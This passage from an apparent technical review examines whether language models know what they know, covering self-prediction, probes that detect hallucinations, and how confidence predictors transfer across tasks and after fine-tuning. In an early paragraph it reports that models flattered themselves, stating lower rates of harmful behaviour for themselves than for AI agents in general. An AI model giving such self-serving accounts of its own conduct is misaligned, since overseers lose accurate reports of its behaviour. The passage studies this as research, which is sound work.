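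Their test of capability is the most relevant to whether models know what they know. Models that saw the test questions predicted their own results with a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.40 when they were asked about AI agents in general. The average of the other models' actual results was a far better predictor, with a correlation of 0.83. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in capability was specific to the individual model. Self-knowledge could therefore add very little to the predictions, so failing to find it here is weaker evidence that models lack it than it would be elsewhere.

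On tests of whether agents follow policies, by contrast, up to 97% of the variation was specific to the model. Models predicted their own behaviour somewhat better when asked about themselves (0.11 and 0.22 on two measures) than when asked about agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). The average of what other models said about themselves predicted the target about as well (0.24 and 0.21), so this improvement may not come from self-knowledge. However, averaging cancels out errors in individual predictions, which makes it a harder standard to beat than a single other model's prediction. The clearest effect of asking models about themselves was that they flattered themselves, reporting rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower than for AI agents in general.

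Training doesn't consistently produce a self-advantage either. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to answer questions about their own behaviour, such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. The models improved, but a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model could. They did find a self-advantage on one task for one pair of models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no self-advantage for Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B when both were trained on the same data.

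The main contrary evidence comes from models' explanations of their behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well a predictor could anticipate a model's behavior using an explanation written either by that model or by one from another family. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. This advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning, so seeing their own written reasoning cannot fully explain it. But because the other explanations came from different families, the result could still reflect how closely a model resembles itself. A fairer test would compare closely related models with slightly different training, like the pair that Kadavath and colleagues used.

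## Can a model tell a familiar falsehood from a fact?

A model asked where Barack Obama was born might answer Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but his name appears so often alongside Chicago, where he made his career, that the association can produce the wrong answer. This kind of error is the hardest for a model to recognize, because the subject is familiar and a plausible answer comes easily.

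*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of false answer. An associated hallucination comes from a strong learned link with the subject of the question. An unassociated hallucination has no such link, as when a model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston answers that she was born in Portland. The paper argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. If so, hidden states should reveal unassociated hallucinations but not associated ones.

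People make associated errors too. The paper's example of a true association is that Obama studied in Chicago, but he taught there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### Sorting errors by their source

Cheang and colleagues took 12,293 factual prompts from Wikidata, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The prompts covered only fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, so the Obama example is an illustration and not one of the test items. Two base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, completed each prompt. The researchers then sorted the wrong answers as follows:

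1. Record the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. Block attention from the person's name, so that later word positions can't draw on it, and record the probabilities again.
3. Measure how far the probabilities have shifted.
4. Label the error "associated" if the shift is larger than the average shift for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

The measure of the shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and M is their average, then

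JS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

This is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing, and log 2, its maximum, if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap.

| Answers | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

By this count, 16% of Llama's errors were associated. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, so some of the errors in the last row probably depend on the subject too.

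Associated errors are much more common for well-known people. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, Llama's answers were 5% correct, 1% associated errors and 94% unassociated errors. Among those with the most, they were 52% correct, 14% associated errors and 34% unassociated errors. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of errors in the first group and 29% in the second. Users probably ask more about well-known people, so these errors may matter more in practice than the overall 16% suggests.

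### Detecting the two kinds of error

The researchers next tested how well different signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. They trained each detector on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, tested it on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
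| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Person's popularity | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Detecting unassociated errors well requires little self-knowledge, because page views alone gave an AUROC of 0.87 without any access to the model. For associated errors, the answer's probability was useless. Measuring agreement among five sampled answers worked somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.84 for unassociated errors, but a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

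The best result for associated errors, 0.69, is still clearly above chance. Some of it may come from the type of fact, since a model might do better on birth dates, say, than on fathers' names. But the result is too high to support the claim that hidden states contain no information about these errors.

Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the models to decline questions they would get wrong. They trained one version of Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. This version refused 82% of new questions of the unassociated kind. Another version, trained on associated errors, refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

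The first version also refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It had learned to be cautious, but it was no more likely to refuse a question when its earlier answer had been a familiar falsehood than when it had been a fact.

### How much the sorting explains

Some of this contrast follows from how the researchers defined the two groups. They acknowledge that blocking attention from the name is bound to strongly affect associated errors, because they used that effect to identify those errors. As a check, they corrupted the hidden states at the name and, separately, at the last token. Both interventions strongly affected correct answers and associated errors, but affected unassociated errors much less.

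The first half of this check is less independent of the sorting than it looks, because the hidden states at a name can influence a later prediction only through attention, which the sorting procedure blocked. The popularity figures are better support, since popularity played no part in the sorting. The size of the hidden states at the name is also better support. In the middle layers, it was about 5% smaller for unassociated errors than for correct answers, but about the same for associated errors as for correct answers.

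The circularity also helps explain why unassociated errors were easy to detect. By definition, they depend on the name less than the average correct answer does, so a probe can find them by detecting that dependence. But the circularity can't explain the poor results for associated errors. These depend on the name *more* than the average correct answer does, so the probes should have been able to pick them out even without any information about truth.

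### Planting the associations

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, avoided the sorting problem by creating the associations themselves. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city, university and employer, and trained small models on texts about half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. Some detection methods worked well when ρ was 0, but most, including probes on hidden states, did badly when it was 0.9. Training the models to refuse questions about unknown people also worked less well as ρ rose, and models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

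A similar pattern appeared in existing models tested on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The measure of association was how much the Wikipedia articles that mention the names in the question overlap with those that mention the names in the model's answer. For gpt-oss-20B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, every detector got worse as the overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the highest of five overlap groups. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 also rated themselves as more confident when the overlap was high, but this is weaker evidence because the averages seem to include both right and wrong answers.

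Wang and colleagues also analyse a simplified learner that predicts labels of +1 or −1. In one region of the inputs, the label follows an association 99% of the time, and elsewhere the two labels are equally likely. They prove that a learner that generalises well will give new cases in the first region a score of about 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so no confidence threshold below that will flag them.

Those confident predictions are right 99% of the time, so the confidence is justified. The result shows only that the learner can't tell the cases it has memorised from those it has inferred, not that it can't tell true from false.

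### Evidence for a truth signal

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, made the best-known case that hidden states carry information about truth. They recorded a model's hidden states as it processed true and false statements, trained a small neural network to tell the two apart on five topics, and tested it on a sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reproduced these results.

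However, most of the false statements were made by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Few of these are familiar falsehoods. A classifier could do well on them by detecting whether the subject and the value are associated, so the results are compatible with the view that hidden states reflect recall.

The classifier did much worse on 245 statements that OPT had written, with an accuracy of 56% to 64% depending on the layer. The classifier labelled about 70% of these statements true, when only 49% were. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that it may have given that label to anything plausible. Raising the threshold for "true" increased the best accuracy to 71%.

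In one example, the classifier did reject a familiar falsehood, giving "The Earth is flat" a score of 0.03 out of 1. But people who write about a flat Earth often add that the idea is wrong, so the model could have learned that directly, whereas people rarely write that Obama was not born in Chicago.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found a stronger signal by probing the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For a chat version of Mistral-7B on trivia, probing had an AUROC of 0.85 on those words, compared with 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.71 at the end of the response.

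They also sampled thirty answers to each question and trained probes to recognise the pattern of answers. The probes could identify questions to which the model gave many different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. They were much worse at identifying questions to which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). This is what we would expect if the model's internal states were similar for confident errors and facts, although a repeated error isn't necessarily an associated one.

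Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*. They blocked attention from the key words of the question and checked whether this changed a probe's classification of the answer. The classification changed mostly on questions about better-known subjects, which the models also answered more accurately. On the other questions, it depended on the answer alone. So for better-known subjects, probes use the connection between question and answer, which is the information needed to reject Chicago as a birthplace.

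Luo and colleagues adjusted the attention between answer and question to suit each case, which raised the AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 0.78 to 0.83 on TriviaQA and from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA. But they did not report associated and unassociated errors separately, so the whole gain could have come from the easier kind.

### Truth or the model's own opinion

A model usually judges its right answers correct and some of its wrong ones incorrect, so a probe trained to detect truth may instead detect the model's judgement. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated the two by examining cases where they conflict. Four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters were given maths problems and questions about film actors, and answered each one eight times. Lu kept the questions that had received both right and wrong answers, chose one answer of each kind, and asked the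 model whether it believed each was correct, counting only confident replies.

This gives four groups of answers, right or wrong, with a reply of Yes or No. If μ is the average hidden state of a group at the end of the answer, before the model is asked for its opinion, two directions can be calculated:

truth = ½ [μ(right, Yes) − μ(wrong, Yes) + μ(right, No) − μ(wrong, No)]

opinion = ½ [μ(right, Yes) − μ(right, No) + μ(wrong, Yes) − μ(wrong, No)]

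Lu then tested both directions on new questions of the same kind, using only right answers that the model had rejected and wrong answers that it had accepted. The opinion direction predicted the model's opinion in all eight combinations of model and subject, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.92. The truth direction predicted truth in only one of them. In the other seven, its AUROC was between 0.22 and 0.48, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

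Scores can fall that far below chance because truth and opinion are always opposed in these cases, so any trace of opinion left in the truth direction lowers its score. The result therefore shows that opinion is the stronger signal, but a weaker truth signal could also be present. Lu tested only simple directions based on averages, and notes that more complex or task-specific predictors might do better.

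### What a better signal would have to detect

Whether a model can tell a familiar falsehood from a fact depends heavily on whether it has also stored the right answer. If a model has learned to link Obama with Chicago but not with Honolulu, its hidden states have no basis for marking Chicago as the wrong birthplace. If it has learned both links, it could in principle detect the conflict.

The second situation seems to be common. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models had to choose between two scientists. Separate questions tested whether they knew the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist and the fact that fitted the right one. One Claude configuration answered both questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist.

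A few signals might pick up such conflicts. *HalluSAE* (2026) describes an internal feature linked to confusing Tesla with Edison and Newton with Einstein. This could be a trace of associated errors, provided the feature is not equally active when Edison is the right answer. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, shows a model several possible answers and reads from its hidden states which one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, this method identified known answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where chance is 0.25. However, it was designed for models that conceal what they know, and a model might also "recognise" Chicago.

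A decisive experiment would keep the subject and the answer fixed and change only the relation between them. "Obama was born in Chicago" and "Obama taught in Chicago" link the same two names, but only the second is true. Researchers would need many such pairs, built around errors that the model makes. Each relation would have to be true as often as false, so that a word like "born" doesn't predict whether a statement is true. Researchers would also need to ask about each fact in other ways, to find out whether the model has the right answer stored.

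If hidden states reflect only recall, a probe should fail on all the pairs. If they also reflect truth, it should succeed where the model has the right answer and fail where it doesn't. Researchers should test the probe at the answer itself and at several layers. Cheang and colleagues' last-token probe apparently read only the final layer at the end of the prompt, before the model had written an answer, and Orgad and colleagues found a weaker signal there. Success wouldn't show that the signal is self-knowledge, because another model that knows where Obama was born could reject Chicago just as well.

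## Does a learned predictor carry over to new tasks and domains?

Most of the predictors described so far were tested on the same kind of question they were trained on. A predictor trained on trivia can do well on other trivia questions by learning that questions about opera are hard, but this won't help it predict success at writing code. If it has instead learned to detect an internal sign that the model is about to succeed, it should work on code too, provided the same sign appears there.

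Whether a predictor transfers to new tasks is not conclusive evidence of whether a model knows what it knows. The predictor could transfer by using signs of difficulty, such as large numbers, that are useful across many tasks and reveal nothing about a particular model. It could also fail to transfer because the model might represent success at recall and success at reasoning differently, so a predictor trained on one would miss the other. But transfer is a harder test than new questions from the same dataset, because cues specific to the dataset stop working.

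### From trivia to arithmetic, stories and code

Kadavath and colleagues compared their four-task P(IK) predictor with one trained on trivia alone. They tested both on the four tasks (trivia, arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA's story passages) and on GSM8K's maths word problems, which neither predictor had been trained on. The table gives the results for the 52-billion-parameter model.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
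|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |

The trivia-only predictor beat chance on every task. It did best on arithmetic, where the difficulty of a question can be judged from the numbers in it. On the other three new tasks, it was far worse than the predictor trained on four tasks. The rise on GSM8K from 0.624 to 0.752 shows that more varied training helps with a new task, although training on plain arithmetic may explain some of the gain.

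On LAMBADA, the trivia-only predictor still ranked the passages better than chance, but it was poorly calibrated. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. The variance of the outcomes can't exceed 0.25, so by the decomposition given earlier, miscalibration must account for at least 0.181 of the score. The predictor gave low probabilities to nearly all the passages, perhaps because they looked nothing like trivia questions. Someone who trusted those probabilities would have discarded many correct answers.

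### One direction for factual recall

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested transfer with a much simpler predictor on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built it as follows:

1. Have the model read a trivia question, and record its hidden state *h* at the last token, before it writes anything.
2. Let it answer, and mark the answer.
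3. Average the hidden states for the questions it got right, and separately for those it got wrong.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. This gives a direction, *w*, that points from failure toward success.

The score for a new question is its position along this direction:

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The method leaves little room for memorising which topics are hard, and it needs little data. The direction worked well with as few as 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the results from more than 48,000.

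The researchers then applied the trivia direction to other questions: the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, the winners of Olympic gold medals, simple arithmetic, and GSM8K. They compared it with a text classifier that was also trained on trivia and whose only input was an OpenAI model's numerical summary of the question's meaning. They also asked each model to state its chance of answering correctly. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

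| Test questions | Trivia direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier was slightly better than the direction on trivia. The classifier's AUROC fell by 0.15 from trivia to notable people, while the direction's fell by only 0.03. We would expect this if the classifier had mostly learned which trivia topics are hard and the direction had captured something more general about recall.

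These results don't show that the direction found something private to each model. Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest that another language model's hidden states would have come much closer to the direction's performance than a text encoder did. The direction also did better only on average, not in every case. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model's stated confidence predicted its arithmetic results better than the direction did (0.913 against 0.835), and for Qwen 2.5 7B the text classifier beat the direction on medals.

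### Why word problems are different

The direction learned from trivia questions was almost useless on GSM8K, and training on more of them didn't help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had chosen each model's layer by its results on trivia, but choosing it to suit GSM8K instead still gave an average AUROC of only about 0.62.

A direction trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of cases correctly, compared with about 50% for the trivia direction. The hidden states therefore contained some information about success on these problems, and the trivia direction failed at least partly because they encode success at word problems differently from success at trivia. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems, which is low for models of this kind and suggests that they answered with little written working. The result may not apply to models that reason at length.

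Lugoloobi and colleagues found stronger signals by training probes directly on maths and code. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, a probe on the hidden states before the answer reached an average AUROC of 0.79 on maths problems, compared with 0.68 for a predictor based on the words in the problem. For a Qwen coding model of the same size, the figures were 0.90 and 0.84, so much of the signal for code was available from the wording.

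Longer reasoning made success harder to predict from the question. Raising gpt-oss-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy on maths from 86.6% to 92.0%, but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. This makes sense if success depends more on steps that the model hasn't yet written. When a question asks for a fact, by contrast, the model can begin to retrieve it while reading the question. However, a small neural network trained on the same hidden states reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the decline came from the limits of a linear probe.

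Probes that judge an answer the model has already written also transfer best between similar kinds of task. Orgad and colleagues trained such probes on each of ten datasets, including trivia, maths, film reviews and common-sense reasoning, and tested them on the other nine. Most training and test pairs gave an AUROC above 0.5. But for a chat version of Mistral-7B, the probes rarely did better on a new dataset than the probability of the least likely token in the answer, a measure that requires no training. The clearest exceptions were between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense.

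Two of their choices made transfer look better than it was. They chose the layer and word position to suit each test set, and they counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 because a signal might reverse from one dataset to another. In practice, nobody could use a reversed signal without marked answers from the new task. Transfer was poor even with these advantages, which strengthens the case for skill-specific signals. It remains unexplained why transfer between trivia and maths was much better in one direction than in the other.

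### Training on many kinds of question

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) obtained broader transfer by using more varied training questions and by adjusting the model as well as reading its hidden states. They took about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, graded the answers of models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and trained each model to judge whether a given answer was correct. To reduce the computation needed, they used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of new ones.

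The training questions included almost nothing from the social sciences, but the judgements were about as good on social science exam questions as on other subjects. They also carried over from multiple-choice questions to ones with open answers. Models adjusted on multiple-choice questions judged open answers better than a probe that was trained on open answers but left the model unchanged. A probe of that kind trained on multiple-choice questions did badly on open answers.

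Differences in method and testing may explain why this result seems to conflict with the success of the trivia direction, which also left the model unchanged. The trivia direction only had to transfer between sets of short factual questions, and the researchers had chosen a suitable layer for each model. Kapoor and colleagues' probe always read the last layer, and they tested it on a change of format.

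They also tested the adjusted models on programming problems, although the training data contained no code. The AUROC of Mistral 7B's judgements rose from 0.66 to 0.85 after the training, and its calibration error fell from 70% to 21%. AUROC also rose for the other two models, but their calibration became slightly worse. The test had only 62 problems, and one of these two models, Llama 2 7B, solved just two. Its AUROC of 0.80 therefore depends entirely on where those two correct programs fell in the ranking.

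### Restoring calibration on a new task

Xiao and colleagues provide the clearest case of a predictor that still ranks answers well but is no longer well calibrated. They applied the general predictor, trained on eight models' answers to MMLU exam questions, to trivia. Unlike P(IK), this predictor uses the answer as well as the question.

| Predictor, tested on TriviaQA | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
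| Trained on one model's TriviaQA answers | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Trained on eight models' MMLU answers | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| The same, recalibrated on 5% of the new dataset | 0.896 | 0.031 |

The predictor trained on MMLU ranked trivia answers as well as one trained on trivia, though the MMLU predictor had learned from far more marked answers. Its probabilities were off by more than 10 percentage points on average. To correct them, the researchers used about 700 marked trivia answers to fit a smooth curve from the predictor's confidence to the share of answers that were right. The correction left the AUROC unchanged.

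Moving the predictor to a new model did not cause this problem. Without any correction, its ECE was 0.017 on answers from Phi-3-mini and 0.029 on answers from Qwen3-32B, neither of which was used to train it. Xiao and colleagues conclude that predictors generalise better across models than across datasets. However, the predictor still ranked answers well whether the model or the dataset was new. Both datasets mostly test knowledge, so moving from trivia to maths would be a harder test.

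Cut-offs can also fail to transfer. For Ministral 8B, a direction learned from trivia questions ranked questions about cities well, with an AUROC of 0.840. But with a cut-off chosen on trivia, it classified only 50% of cases correctly, compared with 77% for a direction and cut-off learned from questions about cities. More varied training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On GSM8K, Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-only predictor was mostly underconfident, while the one trained on four tasks was overconfident, though closer to the truth overall.

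Any predictor could be poorly calibrated on a new task, however good its signal. Suppose answers with a certain internal score are correct 70% of the time on an easy quiz and 40% of the time on a hard one. The probability learned from the easy quiz will be too high on the hard one. Poor calibration on a new task is therefore much weaker evidence against self-knowledge than a failure to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

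### Moving between programming languages

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) changed the programming language while keeping the skill roughly constant. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20B wrote solutions to the same set of problems in Python, C++ and Java, then judged each of their programs with a single Yes or No. The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state just before this verdict to predict whether the program would pass its tests. No problem appeared in both the probes' training and test data, even in a different language.

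| Signal (AUROC) | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |

The probability of "Yes", which needs no training on marked programs, hardly changed. The probe lost most of its advantage for Qwen and all of it for gpt-oss. Much of what the probe had learned was therefore specific to one language.

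The predictors mainly retained the ability to recognise hard problems. Each model wrote up to ten programs per problem, and a score can do well overall just by ranking all the programs for an easy problem above all those for a hard one. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem, AUROCs in a new language fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 for every method they tested.

They also trained probes to predict whether the model's own verdict was right. This is closer to self-knowledge, since a model that rejects a faulty program has judged correctly. These probes transferred poorly between two kinds of programming task, algorithmic puzzles and practical tasks that use existing software libraries. For Qwen, a probe trained on puzzles fell from 0.699 on puzzles to 0.480 on practical tasks, and one trained on practical tasks fell from 0.639 on practical tasks to 0.516 on puzzles.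 Both transfer scores are close to chance.

One kind of probe held up better when only the language changed. The researchers searched for the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict by copying pieces from one run of the model into another:

h_new = h_b + R Rᵀ (h_s − h_b)

Here h_b is the model's hidden state while it judges one program, and h_s is its hidden state while it judges another. R contains six directions, and the formula replaces only the part of h_b that lies along them. Training adjusts R until the model gives the first program the verdict it gave the second. A probe on these six directions fell only from 0.758 to 0.728 in a new language, while one on Qwen's whole hidden state fell from 0.761 to 0.668. Probes on six random directions reached only 0.48 to 0.61, so the small number of directions doesn't explain the result.

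In Qwen, the information the model uses to reach its verdict predicted success more reliably than everything that correlated with success. This gives some support to the self-knowledge view, but the method gave no significant advantage for gpt-oss. Even in Qwen, the improvement came mostly from recognising the problems on which the model's verdicts were unreliable.

### Difficulty, familiarity or self-knowledge

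Kapoor and colleagues tested how much their models had learned from the questions alone. As an analogy, they describe two ways to predict a friend's mistakes in foreign languages. Someone who speaks only English could recognise each language by its sound and consult a tally of the friend's past errors in it. Someone who had learned the languages could check what the friend said.

To separate the effect of question difficulty from that of checking the answer, the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original labels. A model trained on this data could learn only which questions models tend to get wrong. Its judgements were about as good as those of a probe on an unchanged model, but clearly worse than those of a model trained on the real answers. So difficulty accounts for part of what the models learned, and checking the answer accounts for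 much of the rest. Checking didn't seem to require privileged knowledge of the model that gave the answer, since Mistral 7B judged Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B did.

The trivia direction was used without an answer to evaluate, and where it succeeded, it seems to have measured familiarity. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. Some models sometimes replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer, and those questions tended to have the lowest scores. Directions trained separately on people and on cities resembled each other and the trivia direction, while most of the others were nearly at right angles. Questions about people and cities contain a name that the model may or may not recognise, but a question about who won the team gymnastics in 1948 contains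 only familiar words, which may be why the trivia direction did less well on medals. A GSM8K problem about a girl selling hair clips to her friends also contains only familiar words.

This pattern is evidence against a single internal signal that predicts, on every task, whether the model will answer correctly. It fits the familiarity view well, as well as Ashuach and colleagues' narrower claim of privileged knowledge for facts but not for maths. The cue view can also accommodate it, because a cue such as a well-known name helps prediction only on tasks where it correlates with success.

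Plain arithmetic is the main problem for an explanation based on recognising names. Sums contain no names, yet both Kadavath and colleagues' predictor and the trivia direction carried over to them well. Long numbers may be unfamiliar to a model much as obscure names are, since any particular long number is rare in the training text. If so, familiarity would explain the arithmetic results too, but these experiments didn't vary how common a number is separately from how hard it makes the sum.

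## Does the judgement follow the model's knowledge when that knowledge changes?

Most of the experiments so far kept the model fixed and varied the questions. Researchers can also keep the questions fixed and change the model, by teaching it new facts and checking whether its claims to know change too. If the judgement depends on what the model currently has stored, it should change from No to Yes for the facts the model has just learned. If it depends only on which questions tend to be easy, it should not change. Putting an article in front of a question raised P(IK), but that changed the model's input without changing its stored knowledge.

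Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and claims to know the answers to 40 of those and 10 of the others. Its AUROC is 0.80. It is then taught 25 of the missing answers, including 5 it had already claimed to know, but its claims stay the same. Although it now answers 75 questions correctly, its AUROC falls to 0.70, because it claims to know only 45 of those answers and still claims to know 5 of the 25 it gets wrong.

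Fu and colleagues call it an illusion when a model judges that it can answer but its answer is wrong, and an omission when it judges that it can't but its answer would be right. In the example, omissions rise from 20% to 40% of right answers, while illusions stay at 20% of wrong answers. An out-of-date judgement should therefore lead to more omissions.

### Teaching facts without training the judgement

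Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on factual questions and their answers. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of the yes/no judgement fell in six. The table gives the changes, with accuracy and error rates in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Illusions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +2 | −0.016 | −27 | +13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +6 | −0.035 | +6 | −2 |
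| Qwen2.5-3B | +12 | −0.220 | +10 | +18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7 | −0.042 | −15 | +19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +6 | +0.004 | +9 | −4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +4 | −0.026 | +11 | 0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | +2 | −0.038 | −11 | +9 |

Only the 3-billion-parameter model's score fell much. The two smallest models' scores were barely above chance to begin with, so they had little room to fall. The size of the drop also varies between experiments. In two other tests by the same researchers, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by 0.14 and 0.17.

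Fine-tuning on facts seems to have disturbed the judgement as well as leaving it out of date. Illusions rose in four models and fell by 11 to 27 points in the other three, which suggests that those three had become less likely to reply Yes to any question. The published rates imply that, of the questions it claimed to know, the 3-billion-parameter model got about 72% right before the training and about 45% afterwards, which is below its overall accuracy of 51%. This makes the experiment a weaker test of self-knowledge, because training on anything else might have disturbed the judgement too. A control model fine-tuned on unrelated text, or on facts it already knew, would help to separate the two effects.

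Editing particular facts should disturb the model less. Fu and colleagues inserted 200 facts into a model using MEMIT, a method that directly alters selected parameters. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, and AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553. But the model answered only seven of the 200 questions correctly before the edit, so the starting AUROC is imprecise and the fall is weak evidence of a real change.

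Training the judgement after teaching the facts raised AUROC above its original level in all seven models. This kind of training doesn't always work. Two LLaMA-2 models stayed at an AUROC of exactly 0.500 after it, perhaps because they gave every question the same reply.

### Training the judgement on a changing model

A judgement trained on one version of a model can succeed by learning which questions that version gets right. To prevent this, Fu and colleagues trained it on a series of versions:

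1. Teach a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model the answers to 5,000 trivia questions. Sample its own responses, replace only the wrong answers in them, and train only on the corrected words.
2. Save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as it learns.
3. Record which questions each checkpoint answers correctly.
4. Freeze the checkpoints and train one small set of extra parameters, shared by all of them, to predict each checkpoint's results.

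The loss averages over all the questions q and all the checkpoints t:

L = −(1 / N(T + 1)) Σ_q Σ_t log P_t(correct label for q)

Here N is the number of questions, T + 1 is the number of checkpoints, and P_t is the probability that checkpoint t, with the extra parameters, assigns to the right reply. If the model learns a fact halfway through, the same question has the label No at half the checkpoints and Yes at the other half. A judgement based on the question alone can do no better than 50% throughout. To do better, it must use something that differs between the checkpoints.

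| Stage | Accuracy, taught questions | AUROC, taught questions | Accuracy, held-out questions | AUROC, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.0% | 0.702 | 67.2% | 0.688 |
| After learning the facts | 96.6% | 0.575 | 67.9% | 0.603 |
| Judgement trained across checkpoints | 96.7% | 0.803 | 69.9% | 0.770 |
| Further training by reward | 96.1% | 0.817 | 69.2% | 0.809 |

The last stage rewarded the model for its judgement and its response together. Most of the gain came from the training across checkpoints. Among the taught questions that the model could answer, this training cut the share it failed to say it knew from 32% to 19%.

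The held-out results provide less evidence about whether the judgement follows changes in knowledge, because the model's accuracy on those questions hardly changed. Another method of training confidence, applied to the original model without teaching it any new facts, matched the full procedure on the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.810.

Fu and colleagues tested three successive updates. They trained the judgement during the first, froze it, and then taught the model two more batches of facts. AUROC on held-out questions fell from 0.798 to 0.776 and then 0.754, while illusions rose from 46% of wrong answers to 69% and then 75%. The model increasingly judged that it knew the answers to these questions, but its accuracy stayed near 65%. The judgement may have relied on a general sign of recent training rather than on whether the model had learned each fact. Retraining the judgement after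 each update kept AUROC near 0.80.

The training labels may not have to be completely up to date. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour while that behaviour was changing. The explanations matched the current model better than the original one when at least 70% of the labels agreed with the current model's behaviour, but became inaccurate about both models when 60% or fewer agreed.

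### Looking only at what has changed

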